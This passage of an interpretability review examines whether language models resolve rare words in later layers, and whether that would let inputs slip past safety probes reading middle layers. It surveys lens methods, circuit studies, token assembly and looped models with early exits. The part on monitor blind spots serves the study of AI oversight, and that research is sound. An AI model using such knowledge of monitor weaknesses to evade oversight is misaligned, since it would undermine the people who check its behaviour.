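The delay still appears with the better lens, though it shrinks by a quarter in the largest model. It also appears in models that almost always answer correctly, so failure on rare words can't explain it. Results from Pythia-70M are weak evidence about the delay, because the model answers only 30% of the low-band prompts correctly and its output often converges on the wrong word.

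It is hard to tell from five models whether the gap keeps growing with size, and extending the trend to a model a hundred times larger would be guesswork. Under the logit lens, the gap shrinks from the 70M model to the 160M model, and again from the 410M model to the 1B model. The 1B model also has fewer layers than the 410M model, so the number of layers may matter more than the number of parameters.

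### The same computation, finishing later

A delay could mean that the model processes rare words by a separate route, mainly through the upper layers. A monitor in the middle layers would then be reading the network before most of that processing had begun. Bayat Makou and colleagues spend most of their paper testing whether such a route exists.

They searched for circuits, which here means small sets of connections between a model's components that can do the task almost as well as the whole model. An algorithm removed connections one at a time and kept those whose removal noticeably changed the output. They ran it three times on each of five models, for each of the four bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands. In Pythia-1.4B, for instance, the low-band circuits kept 3.2% of all connections and the very-high-band circuits kept 2.5%.

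However, the differences between the circuits had little to do with what they computed. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits helped on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on that band. In every model but the smallest, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that a stricter shared core had lost. Even two searches on the same band often returned different connections. To check that the method could find separate routes where they exist, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. The method detected the split in all six models where the two rules demonstrably used different components.

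They also took the vector at the last position of one prompt, inserted it at the same layer in another, and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. These results come from the layer where the insertion worked best, at relative depths above 0.8, where the answer has largely formed. They show that finished answers have the same format for rare and common words, but they are weaker evidence about the middle layers, so the argument depends more on the circuit results.

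Some asymmetry remains. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Copying a rare word may need a few more connections. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the circuit search on a grammar task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. They did not measure convergence depth on that task, so the only controlled evidence for the delay comes from the copying task.

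The cause of the delay is unknown. The length of the words' input vectors does not predict it, and attention and the small neural networks contribute in similar proportions for all bands, though the networks in late layers contribute slightly more for rare words. One conjecture follows from the default guesses that Gupta and colleagues describe. Suppose a word's score starts at the logarithm of its frequency $f$ and the copying process then adds to it at a steady rate $r$ per unit of relative depth. If a word wins once its score passes a fixed level, the delay of the rare word is

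$$\Delta d = \frac{\ln (f_{\text{common}}/f_{\text{rare}})}{r}.$$

With a 40-fold difference in frequency, the numerator is about 3.7. If copying added 20 evenly over the full depth, the rare word would become the top prediction 0.18 of the depth later. Real layers don't add evidence this evenly, and the formula doesn't explain why the gap is largest in Pythia-1.4B. But it shows how a single mechanism could produce a delay without any extra processing of the rare word.

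### How far to trust the lens

The choice of lens affects all these depths and can reverse a result. With the plain logit lens, Gupta and colleagues found that tokens outside the top thousand dominated the early layers, the opposite of what the tuned lens showed. They attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode those layers. That group contains most of the vocabulary, so a nearly random prediction will usually fall in it. Belrose and colleagues measured the same fault as a bias, comparing the lens's average prediction over many texts with the model's average final prediction. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits.

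Belrose and colleagues also compared settling depth with how late in training Pythia-12B learned to give its final answer to a question. Under the tuned lens, answers learned later tended to settle in later layers in all 11 multiple-choice tasks with reported results, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. This indirectly supports a link with rarity, since a model has fewer chances to learn from rare material. Under the logit lens, the correlation was negative for two tasks, at −0.10 and −0.34.

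The tuned lens might have the opposite fault and favour common tokens. Its training compares whole probability distributions, and common tokens carry most of the probability. It also adds a learned constant at each layer, so even at a layer with no usable information, it could reproduce the average token frequencies, and its top guess would always be a very common token. Gupta and colleagues first checked the average probability that the lens gave each token in early layers, and found that it matched the model's final average. This is weak evidence against such a bias, because training pushes every layer's lens towards that match. They then retrained the lens after cutting the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000, to about the weight of a word outside the hundred most common. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers.

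The second check makes it unlikely that the early guesses come purely from the training loss. But it changed the weight of one common token, so it doesn't show whether a lens trained on more examples of rare tokens would find them in earlier layers. Rare tokens appear in few training examples and contribute little to the loss, so a lens trained too briefly would probably be least accurate for them, and they would seem to settle later than they do.

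How long the lenses were trained therefore matters. The recipe from Belrose and colleagues uses only 250 training steps. Gupta and colleagues used the lenses released with that recipe for their main results. They also retrained lenses with the original code, but this would not reveal a fault in the recipe itself. Others still follow the recipe, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) kept all of its settings. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained their lenses for 500 steps on random tokens, and they concede that this training may not suit the copying prompts. A stronger test would train a lens for much longer, give extra weight to rare tokens, and measure how much of the gap remains.

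Lens quality also varies between models. Some models use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and final vectors into scores. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that the tuned lens has a larger error in the early layers of such models, in comparisons within the OLMo and Qwen3 families and between GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B. GPT-2 shares its matrix and Pythia doesn't, so an early-layer difference between them may come from the lens.

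A tuned lens can also make predictions appear too early. It learns to predict the final output, so it may pick up signs of what the model will predict before the model has computed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. But Belrose and colleagues showed that the lens relies largely on information the model uses. They erased individual directions from the vectors at layer 18 of Pythia-410M and compared the effect on the lens with the effect on the model's output. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model.

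Gupta and colleagues also ran a test without a lens. They took the vector from a model judging whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the vector in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a late one. In three of the four models, this switch happened where the tuned lens had shown all the valid options reaching the top ranks. In Llama3-8B, the lens showed the change too late, because near misses such as "neutral" or a lower-case letter occupied one of the top places. The model had narrowed down its answer by then, but not yet to the exact tokens that counted as valid options.

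These checks support the order of events more strongly than the exact depths. Under the corrections tried so far, common words still lead in early layers and rare words still converge later in the copying task. Whether a particular rare word settles at a depth of 0.8 or 0.7 is much less certain. The models are also small and old by current standards. The largest has 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024, and the one experiment that isolates frequency only tests models up to 1.4 billion parameters.

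### What a late prediction leaves open

These depths measure when a model settles on its next word, not when it has understood a rare word in its input. In the copying task, the target word is already in the prompt, and its embedding identifies it before the first layer runs. The model then has to make that word its prediction at the last position, fifteen tokens later, and this can happen as late as a depth of 0.9. A monitor that reads every token of the prompt would not have to wait for that prediction.

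Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell which of five frequency bands a word came from. Using only the input vectors, the classifiers were right for 46 to 54% of words, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was higher at later layers, and the depth at which it peaked ranged from halfway through the smallest model to 96% of the way through the largest. So a word's rarity can be partly read from the input vectors of the same models that are slow to predict rare words. However, rarity is a much cruder property than meaning or danger, and the best layer for detecting it in the larger models was not in the middle.

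In newer models, too, information about the input can be easiest to recover well before the output is final. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models on sequences from a random process with hidden states, for which the correct probabilities of the next symbol are known. Classifiers trained on early to middle layers were best at recovering what the sequence so far implied about the process's hidden state. The tuned lens's predictions were also closest to the correct probabilities in those layers, and moved away from them in later layers. A study that defined settling as agreement with the final output would therefore place it after the point where the prediction was most accurate.

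Belrose and colleagues saw something similar when a prompt contained worked examples with wrong answers. In BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, predictions decoded from an earlier layer were more accurate than the final predictions, which were no better than chance. Kongmanee points out that the right answer may still be decodable from a layer where the logit lens does poorly.

Common words also settle after the middle of the network, which is another reason not to convert the delay for rare words directly into a number of missed inputs. In the copying task, high-frequency words converged at 0.61 to 0.72 of the network's depth, and in Gupta and colleagues' data ordinary nouns and verbs became the top prediction at around 0.63. A monitor at half depth reads the network before either point. If it relied on a settled next-word prediction, it would fail on ordinary requests too, but mid-layer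 probes tend to work well on ordinary text.

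## How a model builds the meaning of a rare word or name

A common word usually enters the model as one token with its own vector, but a rare word tends to be split into several tokens, which the model has to combine before a probe can read the word's meaning. For short words, most tested models largely finish combining the tokens within the first fifth of their layers, well before the layers a mid-layer monitor reads. But the most precise timings come from common words that researchers split artificially, so they may not hold for rare words.

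### From fragments to a word

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually uses byte-pair encoding, which keeps frequent words whole and splits infrequent ones into fragments that often make no sense by themselves. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7B receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". "Hawaii" takes two tokens with a capital letter and four without.

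A tokenizer's fertility is the average number of tokens it uses per word. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that fertility varies greatly between languages, and that some texts need up to 13 times as many tokens as their English equivalents.

Attention at each fragment can use only that fragment and earlier ones, so the last fragment is the first place where the model can combine the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues use the example of "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might split into "un", "h" and "appiness". At the start, the vector for "appiness" contains nothing about the other two fragments. In layers 1 and 2 of Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, attention copies information from "un" and "h" into it. Over the next few layers, the feed-forward network, a small neural network in each layer, adds a representation of the whole word. Researchers can check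 this by inserting the vector in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". If the model then writes "unhappiness", the vector must have represented the whole word, because the new prompt contains none of its fragments.

Both steps have experimental support. In layers 1 and 2, the second half of a two-token word attends to the first half much more than a one-token word attends to the word before it, but in the layers just above, it attends less. Kaplan and colleagues also split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word. The share of words they could decode fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting as many outputs at random had almost no effect. Deleting the matching outputs also made the model worse at answering questions. When they split country names in two, the model named the capital correctly 88% of the time.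 This fell to 41% without the outputs that matched the country, and to 74% after random deletions.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps more cleanly. They split words that normally have a single token, then compared the vector of the last fragment with the model's vector for the intact word. In Llama-2-7B, "po" + "or" ends up close to "poor", but "err" + "or" does not end up close to "error". The second fragment is the same, so any difference must come from the first. When they inserted the layer-1 attention output from the successful word of such a pair into the failed one, the result moved 53% of the way towards the successful word. For pairs that shared their first fragment, the same swap moved the result only 1% of the way, while swapping the layer-1 feed-forward output moved it 53%. Attention therefore passes on which fragment came before,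 and the feed-forward network combines it with the current one. The two components had the same roles in all twelve models tested.

### How many layers it takes

Using the "repeat this word" test, Kaplan and colleagues recovered most multi-token words after three to five layers, though some took up to 15. The share recovered from a single layer peaked at 64% in layers 5 to 7, about 16% to 22% of the way through the model.

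Busigin and Pinter measured how this depth grows with the number of fragments. They took the last fragment's vector from a word the model assembled well and inserted it at the same layer in a word the model assembled badly. They then recorded the first layer at which this closed at least 80% of the gap. The table gives some of their results as relative depths.

| Model | Layers | Two fragments | Three | Four |
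|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| GPT2-XL | 48 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

Models take more layers to assemble words with more fragments, but in every model in the table except BLOOM, the fourth fragment adds less delay than the third. In Llama-2-7B, even six-fragment words reached the threshold at layer 6, a depth of 0.19.

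The models differ mainly in how they encode the order of tokens. The first four in the table use rotary encoding, which lets attention work directly with the distance between two tokens. GPT2-XL and OPT learn a separate vector for each position, and they need more layers. Busigin and Pinter suggest that such models must first work out which tokens are adjacent, but they did not test this. BLOOM uses a third method and is the only model here that needs more than half its layers for four-fragment words. Rotary encoding is now the usual choice in open models, so fragmentation alone would rarely delay a word past a monitor at half depth.

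Rare words could resolve later than these depths suggest. Every word in the experiment has its own token, so it appeared intact often enough in training for the model to learn a good vector for it. A word like "usufruct" may have no such vector for comparison. Busigin and Pinter concede that their method can't test words that the tokenizer naturally splits, including rare words, technical terms and proper names, for which assembling a meaning from pieces probably matters most.

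Kaplan and colleagues tested naturally split words but did not sort them by frequency. One experiment used 10,000 words from old books and the same number of nonsense words made by shuffling the fragments. A classifier that read the last fragment's vector in Llama-2-7B was near chance in the lowest layers, improved rapidly between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% accuracy at layer 13, a depth of 0.41. The real words it mistook for nonsense were often rare and complex, such as "Unitarianism". They report nothing closer to a breakdown by frequency, and this result concerns whether the model recognises rare words, not the layer at which it does so.

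### Words that never come together

Kaplan and colleagues could not recover 22.6% of multi-token words from any layer. The test may have missed some of these words because it requires the model to reproduce each one exactly. A model could represent a word as the name of a legal right and still misspell it. But if the model has no usable representation of the word, the signal for its meaning is weak at every layer rather than late to appear.

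A model can also fail on a common word because of how the word is split into tokens. When Busigin and Pinter gave Llama-2-7B "advanced" as "ad" + "vanced", it predicted continuations much like those for the intact word, such as "technology". Given "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word, "draft" or "diet". Misspellings and unusual capitalisation can produce bad splits like this, so a familiar word in an unfamiliar form may be harder for a model than its frequency suggests.

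Such failures are largely predictable from the early layers. Busigin and Pinter compared the fifth of splits that were closest to the intact word at layer 30 with the fifth that were furthest from it. A linear probe at layer 2 distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. Later layers therefore seem to repair few of the clear failures, although the test left out the middle 60% of splits, where repair might be more common.

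Assembly also removes information. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single vector. The probes became much less accurate within the first few layers at the last token of a multi-token word or well-known name, but not at other tokens. In "Star Wars", for example, both "Star" and "Wars" soon become hard to recover from the vector at "Wars", presumably because the model replaces them with a representation of the films. A mid-layer probe at that position would therefore depend on the model having assembled the name correctly, because the probe could no longer easily read the fragments there. The vectors of the earlier fragments remain available at their own positions, but "Star" alone does little to identify the films.

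Feucht and colleagues analyzed only known names, leaving open what happens with obscure people and plausible but fictional towns. If the fragments stay readable in those cases, a probe might pick up hints from the spelling, such as a chemical suffix, even though the model hasn't learned what the word means.

### Adding what the model knows

A monitor may need information about what a name refers to, as well as which name it is. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used the vector at the last token of the subject (here, "Beats Music") to rank the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does. They then counted how many of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, excluding common words.

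This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, while the average of the subject's input vectors gave only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J. At layer 22 of 28 in GPT-J, the top tokens for the composer Ferruccio Busoni included "music", "piano" and "composition". Geva and colleagues switched off parts of the network and found that this information came mainly from the early feed-forward networks.

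Related facts therefore continue to become easier to read after the model has assembled the name. This is better evidence for late resolution than the assembly results, but the measure, like the logit lens, is weak in the middle layers, where a trained probe might find the facts earlier. Geva and colleagues also included only statements that the model completed correctly, which would tend to exclude names it hardly knew.

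### When a meaning forms too late

The layer at which a word's meaning forms also affects how the model processes later tokens, because attention at each layer uses the word's vector as it stands at that layer. If the meaning forms late, earlier layers can't use it to process those tokens.

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, found errors of this kind with ordinary words. In a typical prompt, someone holding a fishing rod sees a bank, and Gemma-2-9B is asked whether the bank is a geographical feature. A second version asks whether it is a financial institution, and the model scored only if it answered both correctly. Other prompts stated that a country had renamed its capital, or gave the gender of someone in a particular profession. Inserting up to five unrelated sentences greatly reduced accuracy on all three kinds of prompt.

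They propose that two processes are in a race. While the vector for "bank" takes in the clue about fishing, the question's tokens are already reading that vector. If the tokens read it too early, they get the wrong sense. In support of this, blocking attention to the clue reduced accuracy and blocking attention to the unrelated sentences increased it, both only in roughly the first half of the layers. The logit lens began to distinguish right answers from wrong ones around layer 20, about halfway up.

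Lepori and colleagues then changed the timing directly by taking the vector for "bank" from a later layer and inserting it at an earlier one. Accuracy rose for all three kinds of prompt. The gain was similar when they held the vector fixed until it reached the layer it came from, so it did not depend on the extra computation of passing through some layers twice. Random changes to the vector helped much less. The model had evidently formed a better representation of the word's meaning, but too late to use it in processing the question.

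Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found a similar problem in questions that require two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon as the performer before it can identify Yoko Ono as his spouse. They compared questions that six models answered correctly with ones they got wrong despite knowing both facts separately. In Llama 3 8B's correct cases, the first answer became decodable at layer 8.9 on average, before information from the position where it was decoded first reached the end of the prompt, at layer 10.2 on average. In the incorrect cases, the first answer became decodable at layer 11.9 on average, too late for the first transfer of information, which reached the end of the prompt at layer 7.5 on average.

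This pattern does not hold in every model. The first answer appeared later in the incorrect cases in four of the six models, and in one of those four the difference was only 0.2 of a layer. The transfer times are also hard to compare, because one of the tests used different criteria for correct and incorrect answers. For correct answers, blocking attention had to make the answer wrong. For incorrect answers, any change in the text counted, which is easier to cause and could make the transfer seem earlier.

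The intervention by Biran and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They moved a vector from a later layer to an earlier one, as in the "bank" experiment. For 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. These figures are upper limits on what the method could fix in practice, because the researchers tried many pairs and counted a question as fixed if any worked. Lepori and colleagues also searched for the best layers for each question.

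A rare word could have the same problem if assembling it delays the processing that follows. A post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives some indirect evidence. The team deleted all but the last few tokens of a passage and measured how much the final token's vector changed. In early layers it changed relatively little, so these layers mostly process nearby text. Even there, common words and punctuation depended more on distant text than other words and word fragments did. The team guesses that the model must join fragments before it can start using the wider context, whereas it can start immediately with a common word.

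However, neither experiment on late meanings varied word frequency. Biran and colleagues chose intermediate entities with many entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, so most were probably well known. The assembly times also suggest that a word's meaning usually forms before later tokens stop being able to use it. In Llama-2-7B, a four-fragment word is assembled at a depth of 0.16, while the question tokens in Gemma-2-9B could still use new context until nearly halfway through the model.

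For the request about the aunt's usufruct, the danger would be that the model recognises the word early but retrieves its legal meaning too late for the monitor or the later tokens to use it. The model might then misjudge the request but still write the cheerful note, because writing the note doesn't require information about what the aunt would lose.

### What changes with frequency

Rarity itself leaves a mark in the lower layers. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, took vectors from 1,000 ordinary sentences and fitted a normal distribution to them at each layer, with mean $\mu_\ell$ and covariance $\Sigma_\ell$. The score for a new token with vector $h_\ell$ is

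$$G_\ell = -\log \mathcal{N}(h_\ell \mid \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell),$$

which is high when the vector is far from the typical ones. Li calls this score surprisal too, but it measures how unusual a vector is, whereas ordinary surprisal measures how improbable a word is. In BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three 12-layer models that also use the words to the right of each token, the score tracked word frequency most closely in the lower layers and less closely higher up.

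Bayat Makou and colleagues' classifiers, by contrast, identified frequency better from later layers than from the input vectors. Both results could be true if frequency accounts for much of what makes a vector unusual in the lower layers, then becomes one property among many while remaining easy for a trained classifier to find.

By Li's measure, grammatical errors stood out in earlier layers than errors of meaning. Violations of common sense did not stand out in any layer, even though they could be detected from the models' final outputs with similar accuracy. A monitor that looks for unusual vectors might therefore detect a rare word in an early layer but fail in every layer to detect a strange request made in plain words.

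*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests models' final outputs and suggests which abilities suffer when words are rare. It rewrites a standard grammar test with words of different frequencies. Each item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. The common words occurred about 3,000 to 300,000 times per billion words of text, and the rarest about 16 to 160 times.

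All seven models, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, assigned lower probabilities to sentences with rare words, but their grammatical judgements were only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate with the rarest words than with common ones. The losses were concentrated in items that depended on how a particular word is used. For example, the correct choice is "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" rather than the same sentence with "lolled", because one can lug someone but not loll them. Items that depended on visible word endings were about as easy with rare words as with common ones.

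White and Arase did not examine the model's layers, so their results can't show whether knowledge of the word appeared late or was absent. But the model had used every layer by the time it answered, so where it still failed because it lacked the word's meaning, a monitor would probably get a weak signal too.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured directly whether the meaning of rare words becomes readable later than that of common ones, and the claim about monitors needs this evidence. The EEG study by Marquardt and colleagues comes close. It found that middle layers best matched human readers' brain signals for rare words, but this measure depends on the readers as well as the model. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) used probes at every layer to study the effect of phrase frequency. The probes were trained to recognise the preposition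 "up" and then applied to phrases such as "pick up". In OLMo-3 7B, "up" looked less like the ordinary preposition in frequent phrases than in rare ones. This effect grew in later layers in a version of the test that also trained the probes on words such as "cup". The results show how frequent phrases acquire their own representations, but not when the meaning of a rare word becomes readable.

A direct test would train a probe at every layer to detect one property, such as whether a word names a legal right over a home. It would then compare the probes' results on rare and common words that have the same number of fragments, in sentences where the words are equally surprising and no other word reveals the property. If the probes' training examples also included rare words, the results would show whether the signal for rare words is late or weak.

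## Whether harder inputs use more layers

Rare inputs are often difficult, so if models used more layers for difficult inputs, it would be more plausible that rare ones resolve late. The evidence conflicts. In models that can stop early, some tokens need more steps than others before the prediction stops changing. In ordinary models, however, researchers have found almost no difference in depth between easy tasks and very hard ones. The results conflict mostly because the studies measured different things. None of the studies varied rarity separately from difficulty.

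### Prediction depth in image classifiers

An early version of the idea comes from image recognition. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) compared an image's vector at each layer with the training images' vectors at that layer, and took the most common label among the nearest ones. They defined the image's prediction depth as the earliest layer where this label matched the network's final answer and continued to match it in all later layers. The networks were less accurate on images with a large prediction depth and took longer to learn them in training. Belrose and colleagues later found a similar link in a language model, where answers learned late in training tended to settle in late layers.

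An image can be difficult because it is ambiguous, because it is mislabeled, or because it looks unlike others of its class, and only the last is a kind of rarity. A more basic difference from language models is that an image classifier predicts a property of its input, so a late prediction means the property is also resolved late. This need not be true of a language model, which predicts the next word and may resolve properties of its input earlier.

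### How a looped model stops early

A looped transformer sends each token through the same block of layers repeatedly, so unlike a standard transformer, it can use more layers for harder tokens. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers then runs as many times as needed, and two final layers produce the prediction. If the block runs 32 times, a token goes through 132 layers. The number of passes varied at random during training, so the model also works when it stops early.

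An exit rule determines when to stop. Instead of the confidence threshold described earlier, Geiping and colleagues use convergence. If $p_i$ is the distribution over next tokens after pass $i$, a convergence rule stops at the first pass where

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, p_{i-1}) < \varepsilon ,$$

which means that the latest pass barely changed the prediction. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0005.

A third option is to train a small extra component, called a gate, to decide. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, did this for their Ouro models, which make up to four passes. After pass $t$, the gate outputs $\lambda_t$, the probability of stopping there for a token that has not stopped yet. The token exits at the first pass $n$ where the total probability of having stopped reaches a threshold $q$:

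$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{n} (1 - \lambda_j) \ge q .$$

If the gate outputs 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 on the first three passes, the totals are 0.10, 0.55 and 0.82. The token exits after the second pass if $q = 0.5$ and after the third if $q = 0.8$. A token that hasn't exited earlier exits after the fourth pass, whatever its total.

A prediction may stop changing because the model has resolved the token, or because the model has learned nothing more that would help. A convergence rule doesn't distinguish these cases, so an early exit doesn't show that the model has resolved the token. A word that the model barely learned in training could also exit early.

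### Where the extra passes go

Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn the first 50 questions from several subjects of MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and let it answer in free text. On average, it needed 3.5 more passes for questions about moral scenarios than for questions about high-school mathematics.

This difference may not reflect difficulty. Extra passes improve Huginn's accuracy most on mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it solves none after one pass and 35 to 42% after 32, depending on how strictly the answers are scored. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, it gets near its best score after eight passes. The model may still exit early on mathematics because a worked solution contains many tokens that are easy to predict from the previous line. Its training data was also heavily skewed towards mathematics and code,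 so moral scenarios may have been less familiar to it. That would be an effect of rarity, but the two subjects differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show it.

One of their examples uses an unsafe question, which is closer to what a safety monitor has to handle. They gave the question to Huginn and tracked, pass by pass, how far each token's vector was from its value after 128 passes. The vectors converged especially slowly for the key words, "really wronged" (the model receives "wronged" as two tokens). This suggests that the most important part of a request can take longest to process. But this is a single example, the words are common, and a vector that is still changing may already contain the information a probe uses.

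In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) measured convergence across many tokens in a much smaller looped model, with 57 million parameters and an average of eight passes in training. The median token had converged by the sixth pass, but about 10% of tokens were still changing at the eighth. When a rule stopped processing each token once it converged, spaces took 3.58 passes on average, numerals 3.81, punctuation 4.16 and words 4.25.

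The result for numerals is the closest this work comes to testing the effect of rarity. Numerals exited last in an even smaller model trained on simple children's stories, but the larger model stops early on them. Logan suggests this is because numerals in the larger model's web text are often rare, isolated tokens that it can't resolve any further. If that is right, rarity can make a token exit sooner, contrary to what the claim about monitors assumes. However, Logan did not measure how rare the numerals were, and trained the larger model only once.

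Exit depth varies much less between whole workloads than between individual tokens. In *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) recorded exit depths in Ouro and Huginn on short instructions, chat requests and summaries of long scientific articles. At a given threshold, the distribution of exit depths shifted only modestly between the three workloads.

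### Whether learned gates track need

To judge whether a gate gives extra passes to the tokens that need them, one has to define need. Zhu and colleagues define it by the improvement in next-word prediction. In the last stage of training the gate, they compute how much each further pass reduces the loss, $I$, and train the gate to continue with probability

$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big).$$

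A pass that reduces the loss by 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, while one with no gain gives 0.44. By this definition, a token that the model could never predict needs no extra passes, so a gate that followed the target perfectly would tend to stop early on rare words of this kind.

On MMLU, Ouro's accuracy rises from about 40% after one pass to 60% after two and 67% after four. With the gate, it reaches 66% using an average of 2.5 passes, so the gate does direct computation to where it helps. But a rule that stops when the vector barely changes comes within one or two percentage points of the gate's accuracy.

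Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, tested gates on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations, where difficulty is easy to control. The gates exited later on longer expressions, but they used computation less efficiently than a simple rule that stops when the top answer is far enough ahead of the second. In one set of models, which could make up to six passes, this rule needed 1.38 passes on average to reach 95% accuracy, while a linear gate needed 2.80 and a larger gate needed 3.58.

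The compared models differ in training as well as in exit rule. In the models with gates, the exit probabilities also determine how much each pass counts in training, so the gate changes what the model learns to do at each pass. The simple rule was tested on models in which each pass counted a fixed amount in training. When Popescu and colleagues froze one of those models and trained a gate on it, the gate worked well. On the released Ouro models, where they could change only the exit rule, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of twelve comparisons and used fewer passes in seven. Learned gates therefore track difficulty to some extent, but the model's confidence carries much of the same information.

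Schwethelm and colleagues also trained gates to predict exits in advance. A gate that predicted one pass ahead worked about as well as the original, but one that predicted before the first pass did poorly. In Ouro, the vector that enters the loop is only the token's input vector. Bayat Makou and colleagues could partly read a word's frequency from input vectors in other models, so if the current word's frequency largely determined its exit depth, a gate should have been able to use it. The failure suggests that context matters more, although the gate may have been hard to train for other reasons.

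### Ordinary models show little difference between tasks

Looped models are unusual, and most monitors run on standard transformers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for deeper computation there, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time for the earlier tokens of a text and measured how much this changed the processing of later tokens. If $e_l$ is the size of the effect of skipping layer $l$, their depth score is the average layer number weighted by these effects:

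$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l} .$$

If harder problems relied more on later layers, the score would rise with difficulty. It did not rise across the difficulty levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. The tests used only 20 examples per level, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

Skipping layers in the second half had little effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the top. In a separate test on single prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, replacing one token's vector with an uninformative average changed the answer when done in the first half of the layers, but had minimal effect in the second half. The model had evidently extracted the information for its answer from the question by about mid-depth, which is encouraging for a monitor that reads there. However, the tests used mathematics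 and simple factual questions, and answering a prompt may require less information from it than judging it does.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to twelve models of the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compared HellaSwag and GSM8K with AIME24, a 2024 mathematics contest for strong high-school students. They define "effective depth" as the point where a model switches from building new features to refining its prediction, and they located it in three ways. The first uses the layer where updates begin to reinforce the existing vector instead of partly cancelling it. The other two use the logit lens to find the layer where the decoded prediction has moved at least halfway to the final one, or the layer where the top five tokens of the two predictions begin to overlap substantially. The table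 shows their results as relative depths, averaged over the models.

| Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates begin to reinforce the vector | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Halfway to the final prediction | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Top five tokens overlap | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The second row leaves out one model because its value for GSM8K was an implausible 0.07, compared with 0.75 and 0.89 for the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues say their lens measures are somewhat unstable, and the plain logit lens has the faults already described. Still, the largest difference in the table is 0.04, even though solving contest problems is far harder than completing everyday scenes.

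They also compared models trained to write long chains of reasoning with the models they were trained from, and found no increase in effective depth. A reasoning model handles a harder problem by writing more tokens, each of which goes through the same number of layers. A monitor that reads those tokens can use the intermediate results once the model has written them down, even if no single token is processed more deeply.

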